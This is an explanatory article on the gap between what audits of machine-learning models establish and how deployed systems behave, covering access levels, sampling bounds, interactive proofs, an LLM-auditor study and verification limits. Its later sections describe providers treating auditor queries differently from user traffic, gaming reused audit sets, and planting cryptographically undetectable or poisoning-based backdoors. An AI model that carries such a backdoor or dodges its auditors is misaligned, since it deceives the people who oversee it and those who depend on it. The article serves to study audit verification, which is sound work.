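# Audit gaps in machine-learning deployment: what an auditor can and cannot verify about a deployed model

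## What is the audit gap?

The audit gap is the difference between what an audit of a machine-learning model establishes and what people who rely on the audit assume about the deployed system. An audit systematically checks a model against criteria set beforehand. A regulator may want to know whether a hiring tool treats men and women alike, or a hospital whether a diagnostic model is as accurate as its maker claims. The auditor examines the model for some days or weeks, under conditions agreed with the company that runs it, and writes a report. Other people rely on that report months later, for inputs the auditor never tried, and perhaps after the company has changed the software.

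Legislators already rely on such reports. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) lists seven legal instruments, in force or proposed, that call for audits or assessments of automated systems. For instance, New York City's Local Law 144 requires an independent bias audit of automated hiring tools before first use and every year after, and the EU's Digital Services Act requires yearly independent audits of the largest online platforms and search engines.

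An audit can meet its standard and still leave an audit gap. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026) compares five published audit reports with a standard for auditing probabilistic genotyping software, which forensic laboratories use to weigh DNA evidence. The standard leaves key concepts undefined, uses vague language and treats each part of an audit as something an auditor can assess in isolation. As a result, the practices it permits fall short of its intended outcomes.

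### An insurer, an auditor and a policyholder

*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an insurance company whose model approves or denies claims. The company is the provider, the party that trains or serves the model and answers the auditor's queries. The auditor is an independent party that checks a stated property of the model. The users are the policyholders who file claims. Regulators and courts depend on the same audit report when they judge a decision. Because the company saves money on every claim it denies, the auditor cannot take its word for the model's quality. The auditor also cannot publish the model for inspection, since the company wants to hide it from competitors.

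Some auditors are more independent than others. Cen and Alur distinguish internal auditors, who belong to the organisation; external auditors, whom it hires; and third-party auditors, such as regulators, journalists and non-profits, whom it does not hire. Only external and third-party auditors are independent in the sense used here, and external auditors still depend on the provider for a fee.

Suppose that the auditor collects 10,000 past claims, has experts decide whether the policy covers each one, and runs the model on all of them. These claims are the audit set. In this invented example, the model errs on 400 claims, an error rate of 4%, and approves 70% of the men's claims and 67% of the women's. The difference between two groups' rates of favourable decisions is called the demographic parity gap, here 3 percentage points. If the auditor allows an error rate of up to 5% and a gap of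 up to 5 points, the model passes. This result covers only how the model handled 10,000 inputs on one occasion, but a policyholder who files a claim next spring relies on whatever system handles it then to treat it properly.

That system is more than the model. The serving pipeline, which turns a user's input into an answer, includes the weights (the numbers set by training), the format in which they are stored, the filters on inputs and outputs, the routing rules that send a request to one model or another, and any tools the model can call. A language model's pipeline also includes the system prompt, a standing instruction that the operator places before the user's text, and the sampling settings, which control how random the choice of words is. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) counts even the compiler, the program that translates code for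 the hardware, as part of an AI system. The insurer could deny more claims without changing any weights by raising the score that a claim needs for approval.

### What the auditor may see

How much an auditor can establish depends on the access level, which is what the provider lets the auditor see. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) adapted the usual terms for access levels from software testing to AI. Its definitions use three technical terms. Activations are the intermediate values that a network computes for a given input. Gradients measure how the output would change if an input or a weight changed slightly. Fine-tuning is further training on new examples.

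| Access level | What the auditor sees | In the insurer's case |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Outputs for inputs of the auditor's choice | Submits claims and reads the decisions |
| Grey-box | Some internals, such as probabilities or activations | Also reads how probable the model holds it that a claim is valid |
| White-box | Weights, activations and gradients, with the right to fine-tune | Can trace the computation that leads to a denial |
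| Outside-the-box | Documents, source code, training data, results of internal tests | Reads how the company chose and labelled the claims it trained on |

Outside-the-box access is independent of the other three levels, since an auditor can have full access to the weights and know nothing about the training data, or the reverse. Casper and colleagues also describe "de facto white-box" access, where the auditor can run any analysis on the weights through an interface but cannot copy them.

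Authors draw the borders between access levels differently. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, place fine-tuning on the auditor's own data under grey-box access, while Casper and colleagues allow it only under white-box access, so the term "grey-box" alone in an audit report does not establish what the auditor could do. Charnock and colleagues also distinguish access to the model, information about it, and time, which a single label does not separate. They combine the first two into three levels: AL1 (black-box access, minimal information), AL2 (grey-box, substantial information) and AL3 (white-box, comprehensive information). They note that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, whereas outside evaluators of Anthropic's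 language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 had one week.

Researchers disagree about how much an auditor can establish through queries alone. Cen and Alur argue that every auditor should have at least black-box access. They say that it exposes no trade secrets, that the same test works on any kind of model, and that an auditor can attribute an answer to the system beyond doubt, which is harder with documents or code. Casper and colleagues argue that an auditor who sees only outputs cannot study a filter separately from the model behind it, and that no finite number of queries yields a guarantee without further assumptions. Cen and Alur grant that many audits need more than queries. Their point about attribution, however, holds only if the system that answered the auditor is the one that answers users, which no level of access can ensure. Reuel and colleagues accordingly list access and verification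 as separate capacities and count verifiable audits among the field's open problems.

### Two formal versions

The term "audit gap" is related to an older term in financial auditing, the "expectation gap". According to *auditor awareness* (2019), an article from the accounting body ACCA, the lawyer Carl Liggio introduced that term in 1974 for the difference between the performance accountants expect of themselves and the performance readers of financial statements expect of them. In 1978 the Cohen Commission, an American inquiry into the duties of auditors, compared what the public thinks auditors ought to do with what they can reasonably accomplish. Neither definition covers auditors who fail to do even what could reasonably be expected of them, according to course material on FutureLearn.

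Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, carry the idea over to AI regulation and replace both of its terms. Instead of what readers expect, they take what a legal rule presumes; instead of what auditors deliver, they take the access that a verifier can obtain. For each rule *i*, let A_i be the access level that the evidence accepted under the rule presupposes, and V_i the level that independent verifiers can currently reach. Both lie on one ordered scale:

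behavioural < outside-the-box < grey-box < white-box < state-embedded

"Behavioural" means black-box here, and "state-embedded" means the privileged access that a statute gives to state bodies. The audit gap for rule *i* is the interval [V_i, A_i], and there is no gap where V_i ≥ A_i. If an insurance law required evidence that no part of the claims model encodes a claimant's ethnicity, auditors would need at least grey-box access. If they could only submit claims and read decisions, the gap would run from behavioural (V_i) to grey-box (A_i). Seth and Sankarapu coded 21 governance instruments this way.

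The definition is useful because it turns a vague complaint into two things that one can look up, but it has weaknesses. Seth and Sankarapu attribute the scale to Casper and colleagues, whose original has no state-embedded level and keeps documents outside the ordering, so it is doubtful that the five levels form a single scale. The distances between levels are also undefined, so gaps cannot be added or averaged. Finally, A_i is ambiguous. California's SB-53, a law on the most capable AI models, accepts the developer's own tests and documents as evidence, and outside verifiers can largely work at that level. Seth and Sankarapu still rate its gap as severe, because verifying the claims about catastrophic risk behind those documents would need deeper access. Their rating makes sense only if A_i is based on the claim, whereas the definition bases it on the accepted evidence.

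Luck and colleagues locate the gap between two mathematical properties of the same model. Let *h* be the model and *S* an audit set of *n* cases, each consisting of an input *x* and its correct answer *y*. For an accuracy audit with error limit *t*, the property that the auditor checks is

f(h, S) = 1 exactly when (number of cases in S with h(x) ≠ y) / n ≤ t.

In the insurer's audit f = 1, since 400/10,000 is 4% and *t* is 5%. The property that people care about concerns the distribution *D* from which claims come:

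F(h) = 1 exactly when Pr[ f(h, S′) = 1 ] > p, for a fresh set S′ drawn from D.

In words, the model would also pass on new claims with a probability above some chosen level *p*. For accuracy, Luck and colleagues also use a simpler F, which holds when the expected error over all of *D* is at most *t*. The fairness version replaces the error rate with the demographic parity gap. f = 1 does not imply F = 1, even if the provider proves f cryptographically, because the proof covers only the particular set *S*. Luck and colleagues designed a certification protocol to address this limitation.

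Neither version contains the other. An auditor with full white-box access, for whom V_i ≥ A_i, may still have looked at 10,000 unrepresentative claims, and a model for which F holds may have a property that claims from *D* hardly ever reveal. Both formulas also take the model as given, without tying *h* to the program that will answer a policyholder next year. Luck and colleagues treat that link as a separate problem, with separate cryptographic tools. The wider definition, as a difference between two statements, covers all these cases but is less exact.

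### Five inferences from one report

The policyholder has to make five inferences to get from the auditor's 10,000 cases to her own claim. Each can be wrong even if the others are right.

The auditor first generalizes from the sample to the population. If the model errs on 4% of the audit set, she infers that it errs on about 4% of claims in general. Another 10,000 claims would have produced a somewhat different count, but statisticians can bound that error. Cen and Alur treat the audit as a hypothesis test for this reason. If the law presumes compliance, compliance is the null hypothesis, and the auditor's threshold determines how often a sound model fails or a bad one passes. The usual bounds assume that the auditor drew the claims at random from the right population and that the model does not depend on which claims were drawn. They fail if all the claims came from one region, or if the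 company knew the audit set before it settled on a model. An overall error rate can also hide errors in a small group. If thirty of the 10,000 claims are for wildfire damage, the model could get most of those wrong and the overall rate would change by less than half a percentage point.

An auditor cannot infer what answers users get from the answers it receives when the two take different routes through the serving pipeline. The routes may differ for innocent reasons. The insurer may run the audit on a test server that still has last month's approval threshold. Charnock and colleagues describe evaluators who use a "helpful-only" model, one not trained to refuse harmful requests, or who can switch off the safety filters, because they want to learn the upper limit of what the model can do. Their results are valid for that purpose, but they describe a system that ordinary customers never use.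 A provider that can tell the auditor's queries from everyone else's can also deliberately treat them differently.

Some statements in an audit report describe a model's behaviour, such as its error rate or parity gap. Others describe hidden properties, such as that the model does not rely on ethnicity or that it contains no hidden trigger that makes it deny a claim. Inferring hidden properties from behaviour is risky because two models can make the same decision on every tested claim but reach those decisions in different ways. Testing more claims does not help if the additional claims don't reveal the difference. Seth and Sankarapu make this point most sharply about a model that hides a property during testing, since its test results are then the same as those of a model without the property. They consider behavioural tests sufficient for bias and for robustness against specified inputs.

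Another difficulty arises when the auditor analyses the network on paper, or proves a theorem about it, instead of testing the software that the company runs. The theoretical model is a function on real numbers, but the company's software and hardware compute it with a limited number of digits and so must round. Conclusions about the mathematical network may not hold for the running program if rounding or a software fault changes a decision. For example, a claim whose exact score is just above the approval threshold may score just below it on the company's machines. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026) makes a similar distinction for software in general. A sound proof covers every execution that the formal model of the system allows, provided that the proof checker and the rest of the trusted base are correct, but generally no one can certify that the formal model and the formal requirement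 were the right ones.

Finally, the policyholder files her claim in spring, but the audit took place in autumn, so she must also infer from the audited version how later ones behave. The company may have changed how it serves the model under the same name (version drift), or replaced or withdrawn the model behind the name (product drift). After a winter of floods, the claims may also no longer follow *D*, the distribution from which the auditor sampled. With yearly audits, such changes can go unexamined for up to twelve months. The EU's AI Act requires a new assessment of a high-risk system after a "substantial" modification, so someone has to decide which changes qualify. The tested model can also differ from the deployed one at release. Charnock and colleagues favour longer evaluations because longer ones find more, but they add that a model may change so much within 20 business days that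 the tested version is too different from the one the company deploys.

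## How much can an auditor learn by querying a model?

Even if the provider answers every query truthfully and keeps the model fixed, the auditor sees only a sample of the model's behaviour. If the auditor draws the claims independently from *D*, the distribution of claims that the company receives, the sample size limits how far the error rate in the sample is likely to be from the model's true error rate.

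### Estimating an error rate

Let *p* be the model's true error rate on claims from *D*, and p̂ the error rate the auditor observes on *n* claims. Let Z_i be 1 if the model errs on claim *i* and 0 otherwise, so p̂ is the average of the Z_i. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability that p̂ differs from *p* by more than ε.

The proof is short. For any λ > 0, p̂ exceeds p + ε exactly when exp(λ Σ(Z_i − p)) exceeds exp(λnε). By Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity exceeds a threshold with a probability of at most its mean divided by the threshold. Since the draws are independent, the mean of exp(λ Σ(Z_i − p)) is a product of *n* factors, and each factor is at most exp(λ²/8) because Z_i lies between 0 and 1. The probability is therefore at most exp(nλ²/8 − λnε). The choice λ = 4ε makes this smallest and gives exp(−2nε²). Underestimates obey the same bound, so

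Pr[ |p̂ − p| > ε ] ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²).

If the auditor accepts an error probability δ, the margin is ε = √( ln(2/δ) / 2n ).

With δ = 5% and n = 10,000, the margin is 1.36 percentage points. The insurer's model erred on 4% of the audit set, so its true error rate could be as high as 5.4%. The limit is 5%, so by this bound, passing the audit does not establish compliance. Hoeffding's inequality is conservative, however, because it holds for every *p*, including *p* = 50%, where counts vary most. An exact binomial calculation puts the upper limit at about 4.4%. The audit is less conclusive about the demographic parity gap. If half of the claimants are women, Hoeffding's inequality gives the observed gap of 3 points a margin of 2.7, so the true gap could exceed the limit of 5. The usual normal approximation gives a margin of 1.8, which still allows a true gap of 4.8 points.

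Halving the margin takes four times as many claims, and a margin of a tenth of a point would take 1.8 million. But the insurer's total number of claims does not appear in the formula, so a random sample of 10,000 is as informative about a large insurer as about a small one.

### Rare failures

For a failure that should almost never happen, the auditor can do better by looking for a single instance. If the true failure rate is *p*, the probability that *n* independent queries produce no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is at most exp(−pn). This bound drops to 5% when pn = ln 20, or about 3. An auditor who has seen no failure in *n* queries can therefore give 3/n as a 95% upper bound on the failure rate. Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026) gives the general form, in which ln(1/δ)/g failure-free queries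 rule out a rate above *g*, with error probability δ.

To conclude that a model's failure rate is below one in a million, an auditor needs about 3 million independent queries without a failure. Hoeffding's inequality would require 1.5 trillion. Even at that failure rate, a popular system used a million times a day would fail once a day on average. The 3 million test queries equal only three days of such use, but if an expert spent one minute judging each answer, the work would take 50,000 hours, or 25 working years.

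The test also rejects many good models. A model whose failure rate is half the permitted one gets through 3 million queries without a failure only 22% of the time, and one that is ten times better than required is rejected in about a quarter of audits. The auditor can decide beforehand to allow one failure, but then needs about 4.7 million queries for the same bound. If the auditor decides this only after seeing a failure, the stated 95% confidence no longer holds.

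Paraphrases of the same question are not independent queries. If *n* queries come in clusters of *c*, and the results within a cluster have correlation ρ, they count as only n / (1 + (c − 1)ρ) independent queries. Suppose an auditor writes 100,000 prompts and tests 30 versions of each, for a total of 3 million queries. If the model fails on either all versions of a prompt or none, then ρ = 1, the 3 million queries count as 100,000, and the bound becomes 30 in a million.

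### Claims about every input

These bounds all concern a rate. No number of successful queries shows that a model never fails, because a model that differed only on one untested input would give the same test results. Casper and colleagues made this point about black-box audits in general. It applies to any architecture that can produce every pattern of yes and no answers on *m* chosen inputs, a property that *The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) calls finite-set expressiveness. With such an architecture, the answers on fewer than *m* of those inputs don't determine the answers on the rest.

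The auditor can learn more from each query by making an assumption about the model. Suppose the insurer's model never denies a claim while approving a larger but otherwise identical one. Then if it approves a claim for 5,000 euros, it also approves every smaller claim that is otherwise identical. A weaker assumption is that the score changes by at most a known amount when an input changes by one unit. A score far from the approval threshold then determines the decision for nearby inputs too. Even so, the auditor may need too many queries to be practical. Trying every combination of ten values in each of 20 input fields would take 10²⁰ queries. The auditor also cannot establish either assumption by sampling, because each is a claim about every input. The assumptions have to come from the model's design or from a proof.

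An auditor can measure average robustness without such assumptions. In Couteau and colleagues' version, a generator produces pairs of inputs, an original and a slightly altered copy, and the auditor estimates how often the model's answer changes. This estimate is an average over the alterations the generator produces, so a harmful alteration that it rarely produces barely affects the result.

### Using an audit set more than once

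Hoeffding's inequality requires the claims to be independent of the model and of the question. An auditor can use the same audit set for several questions if the questions are all fixed beforehand. With *k* questions, each may have an error probability of only δ/k, so the margin becomes √( ln(2k/δ) / 2n ). Couteau and colleagues use this argument for public audit sets that serve several criteria. A hundred criteria raise the insurer's margin only from 1.4 to 2.0 points.

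Reusing test claims makes the measured error rate much less accurate if the company can learn from the results. Suppose the insurer's model fails, the company modifies it, and the auditor tests the new version on the same 10,000 claims. The new version may depend on those claims. In the extreme case, the company obtains the 400 claims the model got wrong and stores the right answers. The measured error rate then falls to zero, while the rate on new claims hardly changes.

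A counting argument bounds the damage when the company learns only whether each version passed. Each verdict allows two ways to continue, so a plan for 20 rounds contains at most 2²⁰ − 1 versions, about a million. The plan exists before the auditor draws the claims, so the formula above applies with *k* equal to the number of versions in the plan. If the auditor also reveals the exact number of errors each time, each result allows 10,001 ways to continue instead of two.

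| How the auditor uses sets of 10,000 claims | Guaranteed margin (95%) |
|---|---|
| One version, one criterion | 1.4 points |
| One version, 100 criteria fixed beforehand | 2.0 points |
| 20 versions, new claims for each | 1.8 points |
| 20 versions, same claims, company learns pass or fail | 3.0 points |
| 20 versions, same claims, company learns the error count | 9.5 points |

These are worst-case margins, and a company that does not try to exploit the feedback will usually do less harm. But when the error limit is 5%, a margin of 9.5 points is too wide to guarantee anything useful. Using fresh claims solves this problem but requires 200,000 expert judgements, and the auditor must still account for the number of attempts. If each of 20 inadequate versions had an independent 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passed would be 64%.

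### Interactive proofs

Expert judgements and model runs are expensive, and the company usually has more money, data and computing power than the auditor. An interactive proof lets the auditor use the company's work without trusting the company. The company, as the prover, exchanges messages with the auditor, as the verifier, who then accepts or rejects the company's claim. The protocol is complete if an honest prover can get a true claim accepted with high probability. It is sound if no prover, however powerful, can get a false claim accepted with more than a small, stated probability.

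Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues (2020), in *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning*, applied this idea to learned models under the name PAC verification, after "probably approximately correct" learning, a standard theory of learning from examples. The prover claims that its model *h* is nearly as good as the best model in some class H:

L_D(h) ≤ L_D(H) + ε,

where L_D(h) is the error rate of *h* on the distribution *D*, and L_D(H) is the lowest error rate that models in the class can reach. The auditor can estimate the left side from a modest sample. The right side is harder. An error rate of 15% may be excellent or poor, depending on what other models in the class achieve, and finding the best of them would normally mean training one.

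For some classes of models, the company can supply evidence that no model in the class does better. One such class consists of all models that approve a claim exactly when a certain score exceeds a cut-off. Suppose the company identifies a group A of valid claims with scores below some value *a*, and a group B of invalid claims with scores above *a*, each making up a share ℓ of all claims. A cut-off low enough to approve any claim in A also approves every claim in B. Every cut-off is therefore wrong about all of A or all of B, so every model in the class has an error rate of at least ℓ. The auditor needs only a few random claims to check that both shares are about ℓ.

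With *d* cut-offs side by side, the company supplies *d* such pairs. Goldwasser and colleagues showed that the auditor can check them all together with roughly √d samples, whereas learning a model from the class takes on the order of *d*. The guarantee is looser because the accepted model may have up to twice the lowest possible error rate, plus ε. They also constructed a class for which verification takes about as many samples as learning, so a prover's help does not always reduce the number of samples needed.

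The saving in the cut-off example comes from identity testing, which checks whether samples follow a stated distribution. According to *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (2026), the connection is general, because PAC verification and a form of identity testing are equivalent under mild conditions. *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (2024) gives protocols for several classes of Boolean functions.

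### Checking the owner's evaluations

In most audits, the question is how often this particular model errs, regardless of how well the best possible model would do. Couteau and colleagues designed their protocol for that question. The company claims an error rate σ. The auditor should accept the claim if the true rate is within ε_c of σ and reject it if the true rate is more than ε_f away. Either verdict is permissible in between, because even the company knows its error rate only approximately. The tolerance gap is the width of this zone, g = ε_f − ε_c. If the insurer claims 4% and the auditor must accept deviations of up to half a percentage point and reject those above one and a half, g is one percentage point, or 0.01.

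A simple version of the protocol has four steps:

1. The auditor draws *m* claims and sends them to the company.
2. The company runs the model on all of them and marks each decision as right or wrong.
3. The auditor rejects if the share of "wrong" marks is more than ε_c + g/2 away from σ.
4. The auditor picks *q* of the claims at random, evaluates the model on them itself, and rejects if any mark is false.

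The company has to send all its marks before it learns which ones the auditor will check. If its claimed rate is off by more than ε_f, and *m* is large enough for the sample's error rate to be within *g*/4 of the true one, the company can pass the third step only by falsifying more than a fraction *g*/4 of the marks. The probability that *q* random checks miss every false mark is below exp(−*gq*/4). The auditor therefore only has to catch one false mark, which takes on the order of 1/*g* evaluations, as in the rule of three, whereas estimating a rate takes on the order of 1/*g*².

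With g = 0.01 and a total error probability of at most 10%, the company evaluates about 295,000 claims and the auditor about 1,200. An auditor working alone would need to evaluate about 60,000. The company does roughly five times the work it saves the auditor, which is reasonable if it wants the certificate and can evaluate claims with little effort. Couteau and colleagues' main protocol reduces communication by replacing the list of marks with a single count and a short series of follow-up questions. They also proved that any protocol of this kind needs at least on the order of 1/g evaluations by the auditor and 1/g² by both parties together.

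The reduction applies only to evaluations. If the claims come from a real population, the auditor must still gather on the order of 1/g² of them, however many messages it exchanges with the company, unless the rates in question are close to 0% or 100%. Couteau and colleagues avoid this requirement with grey-box access, which here means access to the source of the inputs, not to the model's internals. Both parties can run a generator *G*, a program that turns a string of random bits into an artificial claim, and both can choose the bits. The auditor then sends a short seed instead of a sample and generates only the 1/g or so claims that it checks. If a public lottery draw supplies the seed after the company has fixed the model, any number of auditors can reuse the company's evaluations.

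The proof assumes that *G* is deterministic, that nobody changes it after the protocol begins, and that its outputs follow *D* when the bits are uniformly random. The protocol does not check whether *D* matches the real population. Let τ be the total variation distance between the two, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. The error rate on real claims can differ from the certified one by up to τ. For a group with a share β of the generated claims, the difference can reach 2τ/(β − τ). With τ = 1%, the overall rate is off by at most one percentage point, but the rate for a group with a 5% share may be off by 50 points. The wildfire claims in the insurer's example have a share of 0.3%, which is less than τ, so the formula gives no bound for them.

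The fourth step also rejects an honest company if its experts and the auditor's disagree about a claim. Couteau and colleagues therefore give a variant in which the auditor tolerates a limited number of disagreements. It works only if *g* is more than twice the average disagreement. For *g* = 0.01, the two sides must agree on more than 99.5% of claims. If they disagreed on 5%, *g* would have to exceed 0.1, which is too coarse to check an error limit of 5%.

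When failures are very rare, the company's help saves the auditor almost no queries. An auditor working alone already needs only on the order of 1/g queries to check a claimed rate of zero, and even with the company's help, the auditor can't detect a false denial of all failures until a query produces one. The auditor in the earlier example still needs 3 million queries.

### A blinded test with planted flaws

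Besides sampling inputs at random, an auditor can choose them to test a suspicion, for instance by changing one field and leaving the rest alone. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (Liu and Yang, 2026) measured how well a language model does this.

Liu and Yang trained models on data from the International Stroke Trial, which had 19,435 patients, to predict either death or the combined outcome of death or dependency within six months. They trained four kinds of model for each outcome, which gave eight clean models, then made three copies of each and planted one flaw in every copy. Some copies underestimated the risk for a subgroup, such as women with a certain visual deficit. Others reversed the effect of an established risk factor, or had a sudden step in risk at a medically meaningless cut-off. The subgroup and step flaws shifted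 the log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p) where p is the predicted risk, by one unit, enough to change a predicted risk of 50% to 27% or 73%.

The auditor was GPT-6 Astra, a language model from OpenAI. It could write code that sent patient data to a model and received the predicted log-odds, but it had no access to weights or files. It audited each of the 32 models three times and was not told that some had planted flaws. Liu and Yang set the rules for judging its reports in advance and used a program to apply them.

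The language model found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs, or 96%. The three runs on each model always agreed, so Liu and Yang counted the 72 runs as 24 independent observations, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 80% to 99%. All three misses were on the same model, which had the weakest of the reversed risk factors. A conventional script found all 24 flaws, but its programmers knew which kinds to look for and gave it a list of established risk factors. The language model's instructions also named the three kinds of flaw. Even the narrowest flaw changed the predictions for about 1% of patients, so by the rule of three, a random sample of 300 patients would almost certainly include someone affected. The detection rate is therefore weak evidence of whether the language model would find a flaw that affects one patient in a million.

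Liu and Yang had predicted that at most 10% of the reported problems would be false alarms, meaning that they failed a check against the audited model, but 655 of the 1,089 checkable reports (60%) were. In 412 of these, the reported effect existed but was smaller than the threshold of 0.25 in log-odds, and in another 79 it held for some patients. For the remaining 164, or 15% of all checkable reports, the check found no matching effect. This breakdown is less reliable than the overall rate, because Liu and Yang defined the categories after seeing the reports.

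The order of the listed problems helps only if the model has a flaw. In 68 of the 69 successful runs, the planted flaw came first on the list. But 21 of the 24 runs on clean models also listed at least one problem, and in 11 of those the check found no trace of the first problem listed. A regulator therefore cannot tell from the list alone whether a model is defective. Each item needs a further check, which a program can do with more queries.

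Liu and Yang also gave the auditor the weights of two neural networks and asked it to write a simpler formula to reproduce each network's predictions. The average R², which is 1 for a perfect match, was 0.951 with the weights and 0.947 with queries alone, so the weights made almost no difference. Both networks were clean, however, so this comparison could not measure whether the weights would help an auditor find a flaw.

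## Which safety claims lie beyond testing, and does access to the weights help?

An auditor can bound how often the insurer's model errs by querying it. The company may also say, for example, that the model never denies a small, fully documented claim, that nobody can change its decisions with a secret trigger, or that it pursues no hidden objective. Three results from computability theory, complexity theory and cryptography limit what anyone can check about such statements, and they cover different cases.

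### Undecidability

In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice published a proof that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether the program outputs "deny" for at least one input. The same is true of any other property of what programs compute, provided some programs have the property and others lack it.

The proof uses the halting problem. Suppose a checker could determine, for every program, whether it ever denies a claim. For any program P, one could write a program Q that first runs P and then denies every claim. Q denies a claim exactly when P stops, so the checker could also determine whether any program stops. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can do that.

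This argument applies only to programs that may run forever. A fixed feed-forward network always finishes after the same number of operations, and if its inputs come from a finite set, an auditor could in principle try them all. The question is then decidable, even if the number of queries is too large to be practical. Rice's theorem also leaves open the possibility of proving a property of one particular program, since it only rules out a method that works for all programs.

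The theorem does apply when a serving pipeline includes tools that run arbitrary code without a limit on time or memory. No checker can be correct for every such system. Engineers can still impose a time limit, or use a checker that sometimes returns "unknown".

### Worst-case complexity

Other properties are decidable, but the known algorithms may take too long. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) studied networks built from rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU computes a weighted sum of earlier values and outputs the sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise.

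*Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) states the verification problem exactly. Given a network *N*, a condition φ_in on its inputs and a condition φ_out on its outputs, each a list of linear inequalities, the problem is to decide whether some input *x* satisfies φ_in while the output N(x) satisfies φ_out. For the insurer, φ_in could describe fully documented claims below 5,000 euros, and φ_out a score below the approval threshold. The answer is then yes if the model would deny at least one such claim, and no otherwise.

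This problem is NP-complete. A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps stays below some fixed power of the instance's size. NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, because a polynomial-time algorithm for one of them would yield one for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe that no such algorithm exists. A safety claim is true when the answer is "no", so verifying it is the complementary problem, which is coNP-complete.

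The difficulty comes from the ReLUs. Once it is clear which ReLUs pass on their sums and which output 0, the network is a linear function, and linear programming can find a suitable input in polynomial time if there is one. But *k* ReLUs allow up to 2ᵏ such patterns. To show that no fast method can avoid this search in general, one translates a known hard problem into a network. In the problem 3SAT, one must choose true or false for each variable so that every condition on a list holds, where each condition has the form "a or b or c" and may contain negations. With 1 for true and 0 for false, a network can compute "a or b or c" as

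1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c),

which is 0 only if all three are false. The network then adds up the results, and φ_out requires the sum to equal the number of conditions. A fast verifier for networks would therefore also solve 3SAT fast.

Katz and colleagues' original proof had two flaws. It used an input as evidence for a "yes" answer without showing that the input can be written in a polynomial number of digits, and it mishandled inputs between 0 and 1. Sälzer and Lange fixed both flaws and showed that the problem remains NP-complete for networks with one hidden layer and one output. It can be solved in polynomial time if the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed limit.

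NP-completeness describes the worst case, and Katz and colleagues presented it that way. They verified properties of 45 networks from a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network had 300 ReLUs, so it had up to 2³⁰⁰ patterns, a number with 91 digits. Their algorithm considers both states of a ReLU only when it has to, and in these networks it could ignore many ReLUs. They proved, for instance, that the networks always report "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away. But five years later, Sälzer and Lange wrote that no known algorithm scaled to networks of the size typical in real applications.

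The coNP-completeness result that Yao relies on limits only algorithms that must be right about every network in a class. It does not establish Yao's much stronger conclusion that checking a powerful AI system could take longer than the age of the universe and that no clever shortcut will help. The insurer's network may not be one of the hard ones, and a company that wants a proof can choose a network that is easy to verify. Before an auditor could try to prove a claim such as "no hidden objective", someone would have to express it as inequalities between inputs and outputs, which is itself an obstacle.

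### Backdoors that no efficient test detects

A worst-case result does not show that hard cases arise in practice, but cryptographers can generate hard problems on purpose. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) uses such problems to prove that undetectable backdoors exist. A backdoor is a hidden mechanism that lets anyone with a secret key change the model's output by slightly altering the input. A dishonest supplier of the insurer's model could use one to sell claimants small edits that get any claim approved.

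Let *h* be a model from the ordinary training procedure and *h̃* one from a procedure that adds a backdoor. An auditor's test *A* examines one of them and outputs 1 if it raises an alarm. The backdoor is undetectable if every test that runs in polynomial time satisfies

| Pr[A(h) = 1] − Pr[A(h̃) = 1] | ≤ negl(n).

Here *n* is a security parameter, comparable to the length of a cryptographic key, and negl(n) is a quantity that eventually falls below 1/nᶜ for every constant *c*. An efficient test thus raises the alarm almost equally often for clean and altered models. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved such results for two levels of access:

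| | Query access | Full white-box access |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Any model | Models from two training methods: random Fourier features, and networks with one hidden layer of random ReLUs |
| What the auditor sees | Answers to any queries | All weights and the training data |
| Assumption | Secure digital signatures exist | Certain lattice problems are hard (Fourier features); finding a planted clique in a random graph is hard on average (ReLUs) |

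An auditor with only query access and no key cannot efficiently find even one input on which the altered model and the original differ. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the weights may reveal this kind of backdoor. For the two training methods in the last column, even access to the weights doesn't help. Both methods are much simpler than the training of current language models, and it is not yet known whether the result extends to other popular methods.

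An estimated error rate remains valid despite these backdoors. Inputs that activate an undetectable backdoor must be vanishingly rare in *D*, the distribution of ordinary claims, because otherwise an auditor could tell the two models apart by their error rates.

Claims about every input are harder to verify. Suppose an ordinary training procedure produces only robust models, in which no small edit to an input changes the decision, but someone can add an undetectable backdoor that gives every input such an edit. Then no efficient test can distinguish the clean models from the backdoored ones, so no efficient certifier of robustness works for this procedure. A certifier that never certifies a backdoored model must also refuse nearly every clean one, because otherwise its verdicts could be used to detect the backdoor. The provider would have to supply evidence that the auditor cannot compute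 from the model, such as a proof of how the training ran, including the random numbers it used.

An attacker who can influence only the labels of training examples has less power. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers a secret rule that determines which inputs trigger the hidden behaviour. If training on *m* labelled examples teaches the model this rule, an auditor with *m* such examples can run the same training and obtain a copy of the rule with the same guaranteed accuracy. The model therefore cannot learn a rule that is too hard for the auditor to learn. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, Kaneko found no backdoor that both worked for the attacker and resisted reconstruction.

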